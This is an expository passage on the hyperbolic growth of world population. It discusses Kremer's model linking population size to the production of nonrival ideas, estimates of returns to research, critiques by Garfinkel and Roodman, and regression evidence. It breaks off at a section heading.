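# Hyperbolic growth of world population and output as evidence that people produce ideas

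## Growth rates, ideas and the argument in outline

World population rose from a few million people in 10,000 BCE to about three billion in 1960, and its growth rate tended to increase over that span. It grew by less than a hundredth of one percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, and by about two percent a year in the 1960s. Growth is called hyperbolic when a larger population also grows proportionally faster. This is unusual in nature, since animal populations with plenty of food grow at a steady rate, and those short of food grow more slowly as their numbers rise. Several economists have explained the human case by people's ability to invent things. More people have more ideas, better ideas allow the same land to feed more people, and the larger population then has ideas faster still. The best-known version of this explanation is Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological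 Change* (1993), which models the process and tests the model on population estimates that reach back a million years.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A population's growth rate is its proportional change per year, not the number of people added. At a growth rate of 0.5 percent, a population of one billion adds five million people in a year, and a population of two billion adds ten million. A steepening population curve therefore does not by itself show that the growth rate has risen.

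Exponential growth has a constant rate, so every doubling takes equally long. At 0.5 percent a year, going from one billion to two takes about 139 years, and so does going from two billion to four. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with a positive power of the level, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the simplest case, called strictly hyperbolic growth, the rate is directly proportional to the level.

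Suppose the growth rate is 0.5 percent a year for every billion people alive, which is close to the 0.524 percent that Kremer estimated from the historical figures. A population of one billion then grows at 0.5 percent a year, two billion at 1 percent and four billion at 2 percent. Starting from one billion, the population reaches two billion after 100 years, four billion after 150 and eight billion after 175. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before because the growth rate is twice as high. The doubling times of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on add up to 200 years, so the curve goes to infinity at year 200. At a constant 0.5 percent, a population of one billion would have reached about 2.7 billion by then.

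Strictly hyperbolic growth is also easy to recognize on a graph, because 1 divided by the population falls in a straight line over time. In the example, this value is 1 at the start, one half after 100 years, one quarter after 150, and zero after 200. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted world population this way and found the date of infinite population from the point where the line meets the time axis.

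The general equation covers both kinds of growth:

dp/dt = s·p^(1+B)

Here p is population, t is time, s is a constant that sets the pace, and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by p gives a growth rate of s·p^B. When B is 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on population, and growth is exponential. Growth is strictly hyperbolic when B is 1. When B is 0.5, population has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the equation to a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, and gives its solution, in which a population starting at p₀ becomes infinite after p₀^(−B)/(sB) years.

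Any B above 0, however small, produces such a blow-up date. Each doubling of population multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long as the last. When B is positive, that fraction is below 1, and the times taken by an endless series of doublings add up to a finite total. A smaller B makes the date later. Starting again from one billion people and a growth rate of 0.5 percent, the blow-up comes after 200 years if B is 1, after 400 if B is 0.5, and after 2,000 if B is 0.1. If B is 0, every doubling takes the same time, so the total has no limit.

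Von Foerster and his colleagues put the blow-up date at Friday, 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke, and nobody takes it as a forecast of infinite population. The growth rate of world population had already been falling for decades by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adopts the view common in physics that an infinity in a model marks a time before which something the model leaves out must take over. A hyperbola can still describe a long stretch of history well before that point.

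Ord also shows that growth can accelerate forever without a blow-up date. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of the level, for instance, the level eventually passes any given size but is finite at every date. Roodman points out that a model of population and technology published by the demographer Ronald Lee in 1988 behaves in roughly this way. This affects what the historical record can establish, because the claim that people produce ideas requires growth to have sped up as population rose, which is a weaker condition than a hyperbola with one fixed exponent.

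### The historical scale

The table below shows the average growth rate from each date in Kremer's population series to the next, and the last column converts these rates into doubling times.

| Date | Population (millions) | Growth rate (percent a year) | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | about 15,000 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056 | about 1,240 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | about 280 |
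| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | about 120 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | about 34 |

Population was roughly 750 times as large in 1960 as in 10,000 BCE, and its growth rate was roughly 450 times as high. This is close to proportional, given how crude the early figures are. But the choice of five dates makes the pattern look more regular than it is. In the same series, the seven million people alive in 4000 BCE were growing at 0.069 percent a year, slightly faster than the 170 million alive in the year 1, so the growth rate was about the same after population had increased 24-fold over four thousand years. The series also shows no growth in some centuries, such as the thirteenth, and a fall in population during the fourteenth, the century of the Black Death.

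### Ideas, land and the size of a population

Von Foerster and his colleagues noticed that exponential growth requires no contact between people. If two groups each grow at 1 percent, their total grows at 1 percent, whether or not they ever meet. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the population. Under the rule in the worked example, two isolated worlds of half a billion people would each grow at 0.25 percent a year, while the same billion people in a single world would grow at 0.5 percent. The people in the single world must therefore affect one another in some way that speeds growth. Competition for land and food can't explain the difference, because it slows growth.

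Ideas are the obvious candidate because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up. A field is rival, so if twice as many people live off it, each has half as much, whereas a method of rotating crops works as well for a million farmers as for one. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) treats nonrivalry as the property that separates ideas from nearly all other economic goods. Paul Romer, whose work Jones (2019) reviews in *Paul Romer*, shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing technological innovation into the theory of long-run growth. Kremer applies nonrivalry to population. The cost of inventing something does not depend on how many people will use it. So if a population doubles and devotes the same share of its effort to invention, it makes about twice as many inventions, and every member can use all of them. If the larger population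 made twice as many ploughs instead, the number of ploughs per person would stay the same.

The other half of the theory is the Malthusian constraint, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus. It assumes that population grows until income per person falls back to a level at which births match deaths. Land is limited, so each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the previous one. A better plough raises output per person for a while, but then more children survive, and the larger population brings output per person back down. People end up about as poor as they were, and there are more of them. The income level they return to need not be bare subsistence, and Kremer allows it to differ between countries according to the incentives to have children.

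*The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, by Eden and Kuruc, compares two effects of a larger population, which spreads natural resources more thinly but also produces more knowledge that everyone can share. In a Malthusian world, scarce land holds income per person down, while knowledge raises the number of people who can live at that income. Population can therefore serve as a gauge of technology in periods such as 3000 BCE, for which archaeologists and historians have estimated population but nobody measured technology.

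### More people, more inventors

The idea that larger populations invent more is much older than the mathematics. Simon (1980), in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, traced it to William Petty, who argued in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to be found among four million people than among 400. Its modern form comes from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, argued that a growing population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Julian Simon developed the point in *The Economics of Population Growth* (1977) and *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), opposing the prevailing fear of overpopulation.

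Kuznets and Simon both suspected that ideas might increase more than in proportion to population. Kuznets thought that a dense environment stimulates inventors, and that discoveries in one field, such as physics, prompt discoveries in another, such as biology. Simon considered the objection that additional people would mostly rediscover what others had already found. He answered that each new idea can combine with every existing one, so the number of possible discoveries grows faster than the number of people looking for them. His argument rests on a model of invention, and he offered it as a rough beginning.

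Many economists disagreed. Milton Friedman rejected Kuznets's proposition in his comment on the 1960 paper. The demographer Ansley Coale wrote to Simon in 1971 that cultural history had too many counterexamples, such as classical Athens, which had a few thousand educated people, and Renaissance Florence, which had about a hundred thousand inhabitants, no more than Trenton, New Jersey. Others asked why China and India, with the largest populations, had not become the most advanced countries. In *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity* (1994), a draft chapter for a later edition of *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon replied that poor countries can educate fewer of their people, and that despotism had held back inventors in China, as David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century.

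These cases do show that the output of ideas per person varies enormously between places, so population alone cannot determine how many ideas a place produces. The historical argument relies on a weaker claim. Kremer accepts that institutions may explain most of the variation between countries and over short periods, but the world as a whole should still invent faster when it has more people, as long as institutions do not get steadily worse as population grows. A country can also benefit from ideas that originated elsewhere. In Kremer's example, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was rich because its schooling and institutions allowed it to use technology that others had invented.

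### The inference and its evidence

The argument from the population record to the source of ideas has five steps:

1. Technology limited population for most of history.
2. Population growth therefore tracked technological progress.
3. Population growth sped up as population rose.
4. Technological progress therefore sped up as population rose.
5. The best explanation is that people produce ideas.

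Evidence about living standards bears on the first two steps. If income per person stayed roughly level for millennia while techniques improved, the improvements must have increased the population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) says that before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and new insights about growing wheat or raising sheep led to more people. To the extent that incomes did rise, population growth understates progress, and the second step holds only approximately.

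The third step is quantitative, and most of the statistical work concerns it. Kremer ran regressions of population growth on population size. Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year. The results depend on the quality of the ancient estimates and on whether a single smooth curve is the right description. Using newer data, Yakovenko found nearly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then a gradual acceleration, and a hyperbola with a blow-up date near the present only from about 1700 to 2000. In these data, growth quickened as population rose, but for most of the period it was not proportional to population. Fogel recounts in his memoir *Simon S. Kuznets* that Kuznets warned that several different equations may fit the same imperfect series, and that the best fit can suggest a simple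 law where the underlying process was complicated.

The fourth step follows from the second and third, though there is also some direct evidence. Simon reports that in Britain between the 1500s and the 1800s, people filed more agricultural patents and published more books on farming when the population was larger. They also did so when food was more expensive. This raises a problem for the final step, because hunger may have driven farmers to experiment regardless of how many inventive people there were.

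Other causes could also produce an acceleration that merely coincides with population growth. Each invention may make the next one easier, in which case technology would accelerate whatever the size of the population. Simon argued against relying too heavily on this explanation. He noted that people 10,000 years ago had little knowledge to build on but nearly everything left to discover, and that centuries or millennia still separated the use of copper from that of iron. Yakovenko attributes the change of pace around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. These causes are hard to separate using world history alone, since population, knowledge and energy use all rose together. Stronger evidence for the fifth step comes from comparing societies that had no contact with one another, or experimental groups, that differ in size but are otherwise as similar as possible.

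## The theory that links population, ideas and accelerating growth

Kremer's model has two equations. One gives the number of people that a level of technology can support, and the other gives how fast those people improve it. Together they make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is strictly hyperbolic growth. This result depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much scarce land limits production. Under other plausible assumptions about these two factors, growth accelerates more slowly or not at all.

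### The simple model

Output depends on technology, people and land. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets its amount to 1, which leaves:

Y = A·p^α

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is two thirds, 10 percent more workers produce only about 6.6 percent more output, because they share the same land. The land share, 1 − α, is the part of output that goes to landowners when rents and wages match what land and labour contribute. At a given level of technology, a higher land share makes income per person fall faster as population grows.

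Income per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1). The Malthusian constraint holds it at a fixed level ȳ. Setting A·p^(α−1) equal to ȳ and solving for p gives the population that technology can support:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With a land share of one third, the exponent is 3, so doubled technology supports eight times as many people. The doubling at first doubles everyone's income, and population has to grow eightfold before crowding brings income back to its original level.

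The second equation describes invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and ideas are nonrival, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

The constant g is research productivity per person. Since p is proportional to A raised to the power 1/(1−α), population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology:

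(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of 1. Kremer's figure of 0.524 percent a year per billion people is an estimate of g/(1−α). With a land share of one third, it implies that a billion people improved technology by about 0.17 percent a year. At the same rate per person, the four million people alive in 10,000 BCE would have needed about 100,000 years to double the level of technology.

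Growth accelerates only when the two equations work together, so that a larger population improves technology faster and better technology supports a larger population. If technology improved by 0.1 percent a year regardless of population size, then with a land share of one third, population would grow at a constant 0.3 percent a year, which is exponential growth. If population were fixed, the research equation would give technology a constant growth rate too.

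The model assumes that population adjusts immediately to technology. Kremer also works out a version in which the adjustment takes time. Population then lags behind as progress speeds up, so income per person slowly rises, which in his model eventually lowers birth rates.

In the simple version, the growth rate depends only on current population, so a climate shock that shrinks the population returns growth to the rate it had when population was last that small. *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* (Collins 2013) describes a model in which recovery is faster because g evolves. Larger populations have more mutations, some of which make people more inventive, and the survivors of a shock keep those traits. The paper does not specify the traits, so its model shows only how a changing g would alter the dynamics.

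### Returns to people and to past ideas

The simple research equation makes two assumptions that may be wrong. Twice as many people may not find ideas twice as fast, and improving technology by 1 percent may become harder as technology advances. Kremer therefore adopts a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

The exponent ψ measures returns to people. It is below 1 if additional inventors often duplicate one another's work, and above 1 if a larger population allows them to specialise and learn from more colleagues, as Kuznets believed happens in cities. The exponent φ measures returns to past ideas. If φ is 1, a fixed number of people improves technology by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage shrinks. If φ is below 0, the absolute amount shrinks too. The simple model sets both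 exponents to 1.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology as g·p^ψ/A^(1−φ). In a Malthusian world, A is proportional to p^(1−α), because that is the technology needed to support p people. Putting this in place of A makes the growth rates of technology and population proportional to p^B, where:

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Suppose ψ is 1, φ is 0 and the land share is one third. When population doubles, twice as many people look for ideas, which by itself would double the growth rate. But technology must have improved by 26 percent to feed them, and at that level the same percentage gain takes 26 percent more research. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.26, or about 1.59. This is 2 to the power of two thirds, so B is two thirds.

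The land share determines how much technology has to improve before population can double. Kremer points out that adding capital, such as tools and buildings, to the model can make the land share much smaller. People can accumulate capital as output grows, so only land remains fixed. If labour's share is 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1, technology has to improve by 7 percent for population to double, and B rises to 0.9.

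As long as φ is below 1, growth accelerates if:

ψ/(1−φ) > the share of fixed inputs

The left side is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when population rises by 1 percent. The right side is the percentage by which it must improve to feed those extra people. If the left side is larger, the extra people's ideas improve technology by more than is needed to feed them, and growth speeds up. If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential.

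Roodman derives a condition of this kind for economies with several inputs, including physical capital and education. In his example, natural resources have a share of 0.1, and constant output is unstable as long as φ is above −9. He also finds that steady growth is hard to produce in such models when every input depends on output. It generally requires an input that grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, or an exact balance between the exponents. Acceleration needs fewer special assumptions in these equations, although economists usually treat steady growth as the normal case.

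### Could technology have accelerated by itself?

The general equation also covers the rival explanation, in which each discovery makes the next ones easier and the number of people has no effect. If ψ is 0, φ is 4 and the land share is one third, B is again 1, so population would follow the same hyperbola as in the simple model.

Kremer rules this out with modern data. If φ were 4, a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much. Whenever φ is above 1, the growth rate of technology rises faster and faster, even if population stays the same. The growth rate of income per person did rise during the nineteenth century, from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, but it did not rise by another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth. Kremer concludes that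 φ is at most 1. For B to be near 1, as his population data suggest, ψ must then be about 1 or higher, so research output must rise at least roughly in proportion to population.

This argument applies modern evidence to the distant past. Kremer acknowledges that φ could have been about 4 for most of history and fallen below 1 only recently. He considers this less plausible than a model in which research needs people, partly because systematic science should have made each discovery more useful for making others. But discoveries can also become harder once people have made the easy ones, so a fall in φ is more plausible than he suggests. His comparison of isolated societies provides a separate test.

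Jones had a further reason to think that φ is below 1. If it were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology should have risen along with population after the war, whereas it stayed level or fell. With φ below 1, the same research equation can produce steady modern growth. The growth rate g·p^ψ/A^(1−φ) stays constant when its top and bottom grow equally fast. If population grows at a constant rate n, this happens when technology grows at:

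ψ·n/(1−φ)

In a Malthusian world, the equation gives accelerating progress because faster progress raises n, which speeds up progress again. In a modern world, higher incomes no longer lead to more births, so this feedback stops and the equation gives steady progress.

Kremer uses both periods to calculate the two exponents, a method he credits to the economist Robert Lucas. For the modern period, he takes technology to grow at 2 percent a year and population at 1 percent, so ψ/(1−φ) must be 2. For the Malthusian period, he sets B to 1 and the land share to one third, so ψ − (1−φ)/3 must be 1. Substituting ψ = 2(1−φ) from the first equation into the second gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so 1−φ is 3/5, φ is 2/5 and ψ is 6/5.

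These values look reasonable, but they aren't evidence for hyperbolic growth, because setting B to 1 assumes it. The modern half of the calculation is also doubtful, because it uses population to measure research effort, and the share of Americans who work as researchers has risen a great deal. Some of the 2 percent growth in technology must have come from that rise.

### Testing the model with modern research data

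*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research effort directly. It compares the growth of US technology with the effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. In an earlier draft, progress per researcher fell by 5.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, so the United States had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep technology growing at the same rate. Technology improved by about 1.5 percent a year over the period. Comparing the two rates shows how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology advances.

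The published estimate of 1−φ is 3.1, which makes φ about −2.1 if ψ is 1. Each 1 percent improvement in technology then raises the research needed for the next one by about 3.1 percent. In Kremer's calculation, the figure was only 0.6 percent.

The table shows what these estimates imply for B. It also includes a recalculation by Roodman, who adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of researchers' wages and obtained a φ of about −3. He used consumer prices because inventors in his model use a share of output. In a Malthusian world, output is proportional to population, so ψ is still 1.

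| Basis for the exponents | φ | ψ | B if the land share is 1/3 | B if the land share is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kremer's calculation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Equal absolute gains per person | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| Bloom and colleagues | −2.1 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| Roodman's recalculation | −3 | 1 | −0.33 | 0.6 |

With the published estimate and a land share of one third, B is almost exactly 0, so the theory predicts roughly exponential growth, but with a land share of 0.1 it predicts clear acceleration. Garfinkel (2020) makes essentially this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long review of premodern growth. He found that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its main parameters is estimated from newer data, so the prediction depends on how that parameter is estimated.

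Population rose 750-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1960. Over that rise, a B of 0.69 would make the growth rate about 100 times as high, and a B of −0.03 would lower it by a fifth. In the historical figures, the growth rate became about 450 times as high. The modern estimate therefore explains much of the acceleration if the land share is small, but none of it if the land share is large. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman argued that the important question is whether B is above 0, not whether it is 1.

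Kremer's calculation is just as sensitive to the land share once research effort replaces population. If research effort grew by 5 percent a year while technology grew by 2 percent, and B was 1 as he assumed, then with a land share of one third, ψ would have to be 6 and φ would have to be −14. Doubling the number of people would then multiply their research output by 64, which is hard to believe. With a land share of 0.1, ψ would be about 1.3 and φ about −2.3, which is close to the published estimate and not obviously unreasonable.

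The value of B therefore depends partly on how strongly land limited premodern production. Kremer calls a land share of one third a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor societies devoted some work to cooking, clothing and shelter, which need little land. He offers 0.1 only as an illustration, and it may be too low for a world of farmers. The land share probably also differed between regions. *The Agricultural Basis of Comparative Development* (Vollrath, 2010) found substantial variation in how strongly farm output responds to additional labour. A land share of 0.2 with the published value of φ would put B at about 0.4.

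The estimate of φ is uncertain too. The draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gives values of 1−φ that range from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for corn. Most of its figures for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat are above 3, which is a problem for the historical theory because premodern technology was largely agricultural. If 1−φ was 7.2 in ancient farming, B would be about −1.4 with a land share of one third, and only 0.28 with a share of 0.1. But these figures describe plant breeding from 1969 to 2009, after farmers had been improving the same crops for thousands of years. The draft also reports that research on some cancers became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive later, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder.

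In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question whether φ is so low even today. They linked US patents to records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose. A 1 percent increase in a firm's research spending went with about 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more towards the end. Growth in patents continued to go with growth in sales per worker, but factors common to all firms reduced sales growth after 2002. The researchers argue that the low estimate of φ relies on taking slow economic growth as proof that ideas are scarce, when regulation or changes in market structure could also be responsible.

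If they are right, φ is higher than −2.1 and the historical theory is more plausible. With a land share of one third, B would rise to about 0.33 if 1−φ were 2. But patents cover only some ideas, and a patent may add little to output. Fort and colleagues also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute part of the decline in research productivity to people with less aptitude for research entering the field. That would make ideas look harder to find as the share of people doing research rose, but it would not affect a prehistoric population with a constant share of inventors.

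Modern data therefore don't settle whether B was positive. They do show that nonrival ideas lead to accelerating growth only if either the difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rise too quickly or land matters fairly little.

A φ below 1 also implies that, for a given population, less advanced technology means a higher growth rate, because more of the easy ideas are still available. Garfinkel finds this hard to accept. If the Earth of 10,000 BCE had been large enough to support today's billions as hunter-gatherers, they would soon have been improving their technology faster than people do now. This follows because the model uses the same g for hunter-gatherers as for modern people, although hunter-gatherers had no writing, schools or laboratories. If such advances raised g over time, some of the historical acceleration came from better ways of producing ideas rather than from the number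 of people producing them.

### Acceleration without a blow-up date

Lee's 1988 model has the same two parts as Kremer's, but according to Roodman, its growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Each doubling of population therefore adds a fixed amount to the growth rate of technology, whereas in Kremer's simple model it doubles that rate.

This is enough to remove the blow-up date. If the growth rate of population starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every doubling, the doublings take about 690 years, then 350, 230, 170 and so on, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so population never becomes infinite at a finite date.

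In both versions, more people speed up progress, but the strength of the effect differs. With only a few noisy population figures, it is hard to tell whether the growth rate rises with the logarithm of population or with a small power of it. In Lee's model, faster population growth lowers incomes at first, perhaps for several centuries, before the additional ideas raise them. The theory is therefore consistent with a period in which a growing population became poorer.

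### Scarcity as the cause of invention

Lee took his account of invention from the economist Ester Boserup, who argued in 1965 that people adopt new methods when their numbers become too large for the old ones. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, notes that she based this on farming in Southeast Asia and Western Europe, where techniques improved under population pressure. He calls Kremer's model a synthesis of Boserup and Malthus, but in that model a larger population produces more new methods because it contains more people who might think of them, rather than because it needs them more, as Boserup argued.

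Kremer rejects the idea that scarcity drives invention because income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. If scarcity did drive it, people should have put less effort into inventing as they became richer. This argument is persuasive for the last few centuries, when incomes rose a great deal, but weaker for earlier periods, when, by his own Malthusian assumption, incomes hardly changed.

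If income per person stayed at about the same level, people were about as needy in 3000 BCE as in 1000 CE. A constant level of need can explain why people kept inventing, but not why they invented faster and faster. Something else must have increased, and population did. Scarcity could still have affected when people invented things, by making farmers try new methods after a bad century. It could also have led them to adopt known methods they had avoided because these took more work. Growth from that source would depend on population density and would stop once no known methods were left to adopt.

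Income could also affect invention in the opposite direction, since poor people have less time and schooling for it. Kremer considers this because some very populous countries, such as China and India, have produced little research per person. If war, disease or a change in the desire for children alters population but not technology, a larger population means lower income. With a land share of one third, the larger population would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. With capital in the model and a land share of 0.1, that chance would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income.

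In Kremer's model, population grows over the long run because technology improves. Better technology raises income per person and the additional people lower it, so income returns to where it started. Research productivity per person therefore stays the same, whether higher income would raise or lower it, and total research rises with population. This is why the most populous countries today could be inventing the least, even though the world as a whole invented more as its population grew.

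### Growth from new land and known crops

In the model, all population growth comes from better technology, but population can also grow when there is more land. If farmers drain marshes and clear forests until they have 10 percent more land of the same quality, the land can support 10 percent more people with the same methods. Someone estimating technology from population, assuming fixed land and a land share of one third, would wrongly infer that technology had improved by about 3 percent.

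Garfinkel argues that this leads the model to overstate the role of innovation. He attributes the growth of China's economy between about 200 and 1800 CE largely to new crops, reclaimed land, larger markets and changes in property rights. Farmers adopted early-ripening rice from Champa, in present-day Vietnam, and later planted American crops where rice and wheat would not grow. They turned marshes into rice paddies and cut terraces into hills. New machines and better farming practices seem to have contributed less. Garfinkel also attributes much of the growth in Europe and China in the early modern period to larger markets and new crops.

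Some of these changes fit the theory better than others. When a crop spreads to another region, new people begin to use an existing idea, and Kremer allows for very long delays before a technology reaches everyone. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, Roodman added that economists normally count institutions and culture as part of technology, since they affect how much a society produces from given inputs. A larger population may contain more societies that try different arrangements, and others can copy the successful ones. Garfinkel replied that he doubted that institutions and culture change mainly through an accumulation of ideas, because the forces behind them seem more structural.

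Reclaimed land is harder to treat as an idea, but it doesn't easily explain a long acceleration. If people cleared land in proportion to their numbers, each person would have as much as before, and population could keep growing at a steady rate. For growth to speed up, land would have to expand faster and faster relative to population, even though people usually clear the best land first.

The American crops are the most troublesome case because of their timing. Potatoes and maize reached Europe, Asia and Africa after 1492, and the growth rate of world population more than doubled between the sixteenth century and the early nineteenth. Garfinkel regards the transfer as something of a fluke, which could have raised growth without any increase in the rate of invention. He accepts that it could also count as a result of technological progress, since Europeans needed ships and navigation good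 enough to cross the Atlantic. On that view, better technology caused the growth, but the size of the increase depended on which plants happened to grow in the Americas.

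## Regressions of population growth on population size

The statistical evidence for hyperbolic growth began with a 1960 article in *Science*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years. Kremer later tested the growth rate itself, over a million years. In both analyses, the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population, but that result depends heavily on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Before 1700, the growth rate rose much less steeply with population.

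### The 1960 curve

Crowding slows population growth among fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might differ because they can communicate. Creatures that communicate poorly have to compete with one another, whereas people can form coalitions, and a population whose members are all closely linked can act like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may cope better with hazards, so the growth rate may rise with population. This argument covers cooperation in general, including irrigation works and trade as well as inventions, so even a perfect fit to the population data would not show that ideas were the cause.

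They assumed that the growth rate was proportional to some power of population and gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed to copy another. The curve that fitted best was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years left before the blow-up date, estimated at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent. The scale exponent B is 1 divided by the exponent on τ, or 1.01, so the curve is almost strictly hyperbolic.

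Population on this curve doubles when τ shrinks to 2^(−1/0.99) of its earlier value, which is just under half, so each doubling takes about half of the time left. The next doubling would take about 100 years from 1827, when 200 years were left, and about 34 years from 1960. The growth rate is 0.99/τ, or 0.5 percent a year in 1827 and 1.5 percent in 1960. World population grew faster than the curve implies in the 1960s, at about 2 percent a year.

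Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, with the population figures they could have had, Napoleon would have predicted the blow-up date to within 30 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Charlemagne to within 300. They also ran the curve backwards and found about 200,000 people a million years ago, not far from the 125,000 in Kremer's series. The curve does much worse in between. It gives 28 million people in 5000 BCE, when Kremer's series has five million. For the year 1 it gives 95 million, against 170 million in Kremer's series and about 300 million in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). The 7 percent error is the curve's error against the 24 chosen estimates, and other scholars' estimates for the same dates differ from those 24 by far more than 7 percent.

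Critics found the curve suspiciously simple and objected that it had no model behind it, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025). As more population data appeared, other researchers obtained exponents on τ between 0.7 and 1, which correspond to values of B between 1 and about 1.4. Kremer supplied the missing model and a different way to test the pattern.

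### Kremer's regressions

Kremer divided the years from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each period with the average growth rate during it. A regression finds the straight line that comes closest to the 37 resulting points. His simple model predicts a line that starts at zero and slopes upward. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the line would be flat, at a positive growth rate.

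Regressing growth on population size handles shocks better than fitting a curve to population over time. After the Black Death, world population stayed below its earlier level for decades, and a fitted curve would be wrong for all of that time. The regression starts each period from the actual population, so the plague adds to the model's error only in the century when it struck.

The line has a slope of 0.524, so each additional billion people goes with population growth that is 0.524 percentage points a year faster. The standard error, which measures how far chance might have shifted the estimate, is 0.026, so the slope is about twenty standard errors above zero. The line meets the vertical axis at almost exactly zero, as the model predicts. Differences in population account for 92 percent of the variance in growth rates (R² = 0.92). The 1960 curve implies nearly the same relationship,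 with a growth rate of 0.525 percent at one billion people.

Kremer repeated the test on later periods only, on periods of equal length, and on three other series of world population estimates, by Deevey, Clark and Durand. He also ran versions that give long periods more weight than short ones.

| Population figures | Periods | Slope (standard error) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main series from 1,000,000 BCE | 37 | 0.524 (0.026) | 0.92 |
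| Main series from 200 BCE | 27 | 0.537 (0.033) | 0.91 |
| Main series from 1,000,000 BCE, weighted | 37 | 0.504 (0.037) | 0.62 |
| Main series from 200 BCE, weighted | 27 | 0.548 (0.038) | 0.79 |
| Main series from 200 BCE, equal periods | 11 | 1.11 (0.155) | 0.85 |
| Deevey | 10 | 0.522 (0.030) | 0.98 |
| Clark | 18 | 0.497 (0.058) | 0.82 |
| Durand | 5 | 0.816 (0.062) | 0.98 |

The slope of 1.11 is less of an outlier than it looks, because the equal periods last about 200 years each. If growth speeds up as population rises, it also speeds up within a period, so the average rate over the period can be well above the rate at its start. But the fitted line has a negative intercept. It predicts that any population below about 170 million would shrink, and 170 million is Kremer's figure for world population in the year 1.

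Separate regressions for Europe, China and India from 200 BCE to 1975 gave slopes of 1.55, 1.21 and 4.08 points per billion inhabitants of the region. These are higher than the world slope of 0.524 partly because each region held only a fraction of the world's people. China, for example, had about 30 percent in both 1200 and 1600. If its growth had depended on world population at the world slope, the slope against its own population would have been about 1.7. The regional results therefore can't show whether a region grew because of its own inventors or because of everyone's. The fit is also looser, and in China population accounts for only 30 percent of the variance. The regional results are more useful for timing, since they show that population was already a statistically significant predictor of growth in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industrialisation affected either population.

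A straight line assumes that B is 1. When Kremer estimated B, he obtained 1.03 and 1.22 with weighting and 0.91 and 1.43 without it, depending on whether he included the 1970s and 1980s, when growth had levelled off. All four estimates are far above 0, the value for exponential growth. But their standard errors of about 0.1 seem too small, because the two unweighted estimates differ by about 0.5 despite using almost the same data. Kremer advised treating the figures with skepticism, because a wide range of exponents fits the data nearly as well as the best one.

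### Errors in the figures and the pull of recent periods

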